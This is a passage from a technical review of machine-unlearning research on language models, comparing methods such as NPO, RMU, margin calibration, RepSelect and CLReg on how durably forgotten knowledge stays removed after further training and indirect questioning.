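At *p* = 5 percent, the margin can't be lower than −2.9, which is above the smallest retrained model's −4.01. Yin and colleagues assume the retain term keeps the average of the right-hand side above some floor. If that floor is higher than the retrained model's margin, the unlearned model's margin can't fall that low.

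The floor is plausible for NPO because its push fades. For RMU and gradient difference, the floor is assumed rather than derived, on the grounds that the push from these losses doesn't fade. This doesn't fit RMU well, because its push weakens as activations approach their target. RMU's loss also never refers to the correct token, so the argument gives little basis for predicting that token's final probability.

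Measuring the right-hand side directly avoids the assumption. The measured value was above the retrained model's margin in 34 of the 42 cases, including RMU at the two smaller sizes but not the largest. This confirms the pattern in those cases but doesn't explain it, because the same measurement gives the margin itself.

Plain gradient ascent has no such point of balance because it has no retain term. In the 1-billion-parameter run that ended with a model utility of zero, the margin finished about 71 below the retrained model's. Even after further training on forget-set examples, the model's answers had a word overlap of only 0.04 with the correct ones. A destroyed model can therefore get a good durability score, just as it can get a good forget score.

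### Margin calibration

The proposed correction, margin calibration, is a short extra round of training after unlearning. It adds this loss at every answer token:

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\left(1+e^{\kappa\,(m-m_{\text{retrained}})}\right), \qquad \kappa = 5.$$

The loss pushes the margin down at 99 percent of its maximum strength when the margin is 1 above the retrained model's, 50 percent when the two are equal, and under 1 percent when it is 1 below. Unlike NPO, it pushes strongly until the margin reaches the retrained model's, and unlike gradient ascent, it then weakens. Training also keeps the original method's loss and includes a KL term on unrelated instructions to limit other changes.

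To test whether unlearning lasts, Yin and colleagues trained each model on 20 forget-set examples and measured ROUGE-L overlap on the remaining forget-set questions, where higher overlap means less durable unlearning. On the smallest model, the 14 methods averaged 0.41 without the correction and 0.18 with it. The seven NPO variants were designed to be more durable, but without the correction they also averaged 0.41, worse than ordinary NPO's 0.35.

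When asked about an invented author born in Taipei, the model gave a wrong name after gradient difference, but the brief training restored the right one. The corrected model first produced only repeated punctuation, and after the same training it answered that the name was not provided.

This also caused a large loss of retained knowledge. Average utility on the smallest model fell from 0.27 to 0.11 when the same software scored both versions. The paper's main comparison gives a larger fall, from 0.44 to 0.11, because it mixes scores from two evaluation programs. RMU's overlap after further training fell from 0.47 to 0.03, but its utility fell to zero, so it is hard to call that model a success.

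The 3-billion-parameter results are more encouraging for general ability:

| Method | Overlap after further training | Model utility | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.43 → 0.23 | 0.32 → 0.13 | 61.2% → 60.8% |
| NPO | 0.30 → 0.26 | 0.13 → 0.07 | 61.8% → 61.6% |
| SimNPO | 0.54 → 0.00 | 0.35 → 0.08 | 61.5% → 60.8% |
| RMU | 0.47 → 0.04 | 0.35 → 0.17 | 59.7% → 60.1% |
| JensUn | 0.56 → 0.16 | 0.34 → 0.03 | 61.4% → 42.8% |

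MMLU accuracy was nearly unchanged for most methods, but TOFU utility, which includes questions about the other invented authors, fell by about half or more. Yin and colleagues found that part of this drop came from applying the unlearning objective to words that the forget and retain sets share, and that this part could be avoided for some methods. They attribute the rest to lowering the margin itself.

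The correction also overshoots. On the smallest model, the average margin ended 31 below the retrained model's, since nothing in the added loss raises it again. Forgotten records then stand out for their unusually high loss, which is a privacy problem. One membership inference test scored 0.85 before the correction and 0.17 after it, where 0.5 means the test can't tell members from non-members. A score of 0.17 is about as revealing as 0.83, because an attacker can reverse the guesses.

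A lower margin may make forgetting last. Across the three model sizes, the rank correlation between the margin and the overlap after further training was 0.78 to 0.91. However, these correlations pool corrected and uncorrected models, so they may partly reflect other differences between the two groups.

### Similar forget scores, different durability

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, included a useful control: they gave the retrained model the same further training as the unlearned ones. Any rise in its score shows how much the training itself teaches. The table gives their TOFU results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model:

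| Model | Extraction strength after unlearning | After further training on both sets | Utility after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| RMU | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Gradient difference | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

Before the further training, RMU nearly matches the retrained model in forgetting and utility. Afterwards, it holds far more of the forgotten answers than NPO does. NPO's forgetting also lasted longer than RMU's at all three model sizes that Yin and colleagues tested. On TOFU, then, acting on activations doesn't by itself make forgetting more durable. RMU may be easy to reverse because it makes the activations useless to later layers without changing how those layers process usable ones.

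Chen and colleagues found that forgetting tended to last longer when unlearning changed weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. The distance the weights moved from their original values, which is commonly proposed as a predictor of durability, was a poor one. When they excluded their own method, the rank correlation with the amount of knowledge that returned was −0.74 for the first predictor and −0.10 for distance. The first predictor separates selective edits from diffuse ones well, but ranks diffuse methods such as RMU and NPO only roughly.

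A weight's gradient is proportional to the activation entering it. If that activation is near zero on retained text, further training on that text barely changes the weight, so an unlearning edit to the weight survives. The edit is less protected if the further training includes forget-set text, which makes the input active again.

### RepSelect and CLReg

RepSelect applies the same selectivity to directions in the activations instead of single weights. Sondej and colleagues found that when they trained further on forget-set material, 34 percent of the change within the directions they analysed was in the 50 strongest. The share was 33 to 41 percent for the existing unlearning methods and about 6 percent for RepSelect. Existing methods therefore edit much the same directions that later training restores. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* similarly finds that unlearning mostly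 changes the dominant components of activations and leaves the minor ones alone.

Sondej and colleagues tested three models on five datasets, using only knowledge or behaviour the models already had, which avoids the problem Deeb and Roger found with inserted facts. They measured how far the probability of the unwanted answers remained below its original level after further training. This reduction was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best of five other methods (median 10).

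That ratio reflects both durability and how much each method unlearned to begin with. Every method had to stay within the same small limit on changes to ordinary text, and within that limit the other methods barely unlearned hazardous biology. The results for harmful answers about animals isolate durability better, because other methods matched RepSelect before the further training and then lost almost all their effect. RepSelect retained a reduction of only about 13 percent per token, though Sondej and colleagues point out that this compounds over a long answer. The knowledge results were much stronger. Longer unlearning runs also gave lower forget scores but less durable forgetting, so choosing a model by its forget score could favor a less durable one.

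Tang and Khanna conclude that separating the activations with CLReg slows relearning but doesn't prevent it. A model unlearned with SimNPO alone regained 53 percent of the lost answer probability within 32 steps of further training on TOFU. Adding CLReg slowed the recovery for SimNPO and gradient difference. For gradient difference, the average share regained during the test fell from 38 to 13 percent. Models unlearned with NPO regained only about 7 percent without CLReg and 8 percent with it.

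The evidence for durable forgetting is therefore stronger for RepSelect, although the two studies used different data and measures. Tang and Khanna compared the same unlearning methods with and without CLReg, though, which helps isolate the effect of separating activations.

### Facts reached by inference

A model can also retain knowledge that it reveals only when questioned indirectly. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built indirect questions from facts that models were meant to forget. For the fact that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, one question is on which continent he held citizenship. Other questions require the model to eliminate alternatives or to reason backwards from a false consequence. The benchmark covers six reasoning structures, six unlearning methods and three models.

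After unlearning, a model's score on direct questions is a poor guide to what it can still work out. On Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent removed 72 percent of the original accuracy on direct questions but only 33 percent on elimination questions. NPO removed 72 and 31 percent. RMU removed only 22 percent on direct questions but 81 percent on elimination questions, and only 7 percent when the model had to apply a general rule to a particular case.

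However, a model can answer some questions correctly without retaining the target knowledge. Someone who doesn't know Louis Joseph's nationality might guess Europe from his name, and the wording of an elimination question can reveal part of the answer. Comparing the results with those of a model retrained without the target data would show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from such clues.

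Qian and colleagues also used three recovery tests, and forgotten answers often returned. For most methods, they returned more often on indirect questions than on direct ones. Because the tests supplied no new information, the recovered answers are good evidence of suppression.

### Does selectivity ease the trade-off?

None of the six methods in that benchmark combined strong forgetting, resistance to recovery and intact reasoning. On one dataset with Llama, PALU removed 93 percent of the target accuracy and resisted recovery well, but it halved the model's reasoning score. RMU preserved 99 percent of the reasoning score but removed little of the target knowledge. *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026) likewise finds that methods that edit activations or parameters generally resist recovery better than output-level ones but often reduce general ability substantially.

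Chen and colleagues' pruning method tests whether a more selective edit can do better. It sets to zero the weights that matter most for the forget set relative to the retain set. They compared it with RMU and an earlier pruning method on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Method | Cybersecurity accuracy after unlearning | After further training | MMLU after unlearning |
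|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3% | 58.1% | 78.8% |
| RMU | 47.9% | 55.2% | 78.2% |
| Earlier selective pruning | 51.5% | 51.3% | 76.4% |
| Forget-retain pruning | 42.9% | 41.7% | 66.8% |

The effects of both kinds of pruning lasted, while RMU lost most of its effect. The earlier pruning method kept nearly all of the model's MMLU accuracy but removed little target knowledge. The newer one removed more but lowered MMLU accuracy by 12 points, though the model still scored well above chance. Selectivity therefore made forgetting durable in this test, but further forgetting still reduced general ability.

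RepSelect appears to do better, with MMLU accuracy within 1 to 2 percent of the original across the models tested, but Chen and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. RepSelect's two main measures of damage, average MMLU accuracy and the change in predictions on Wikipedia text, could also miss a loss of knowledge closely related to the target.
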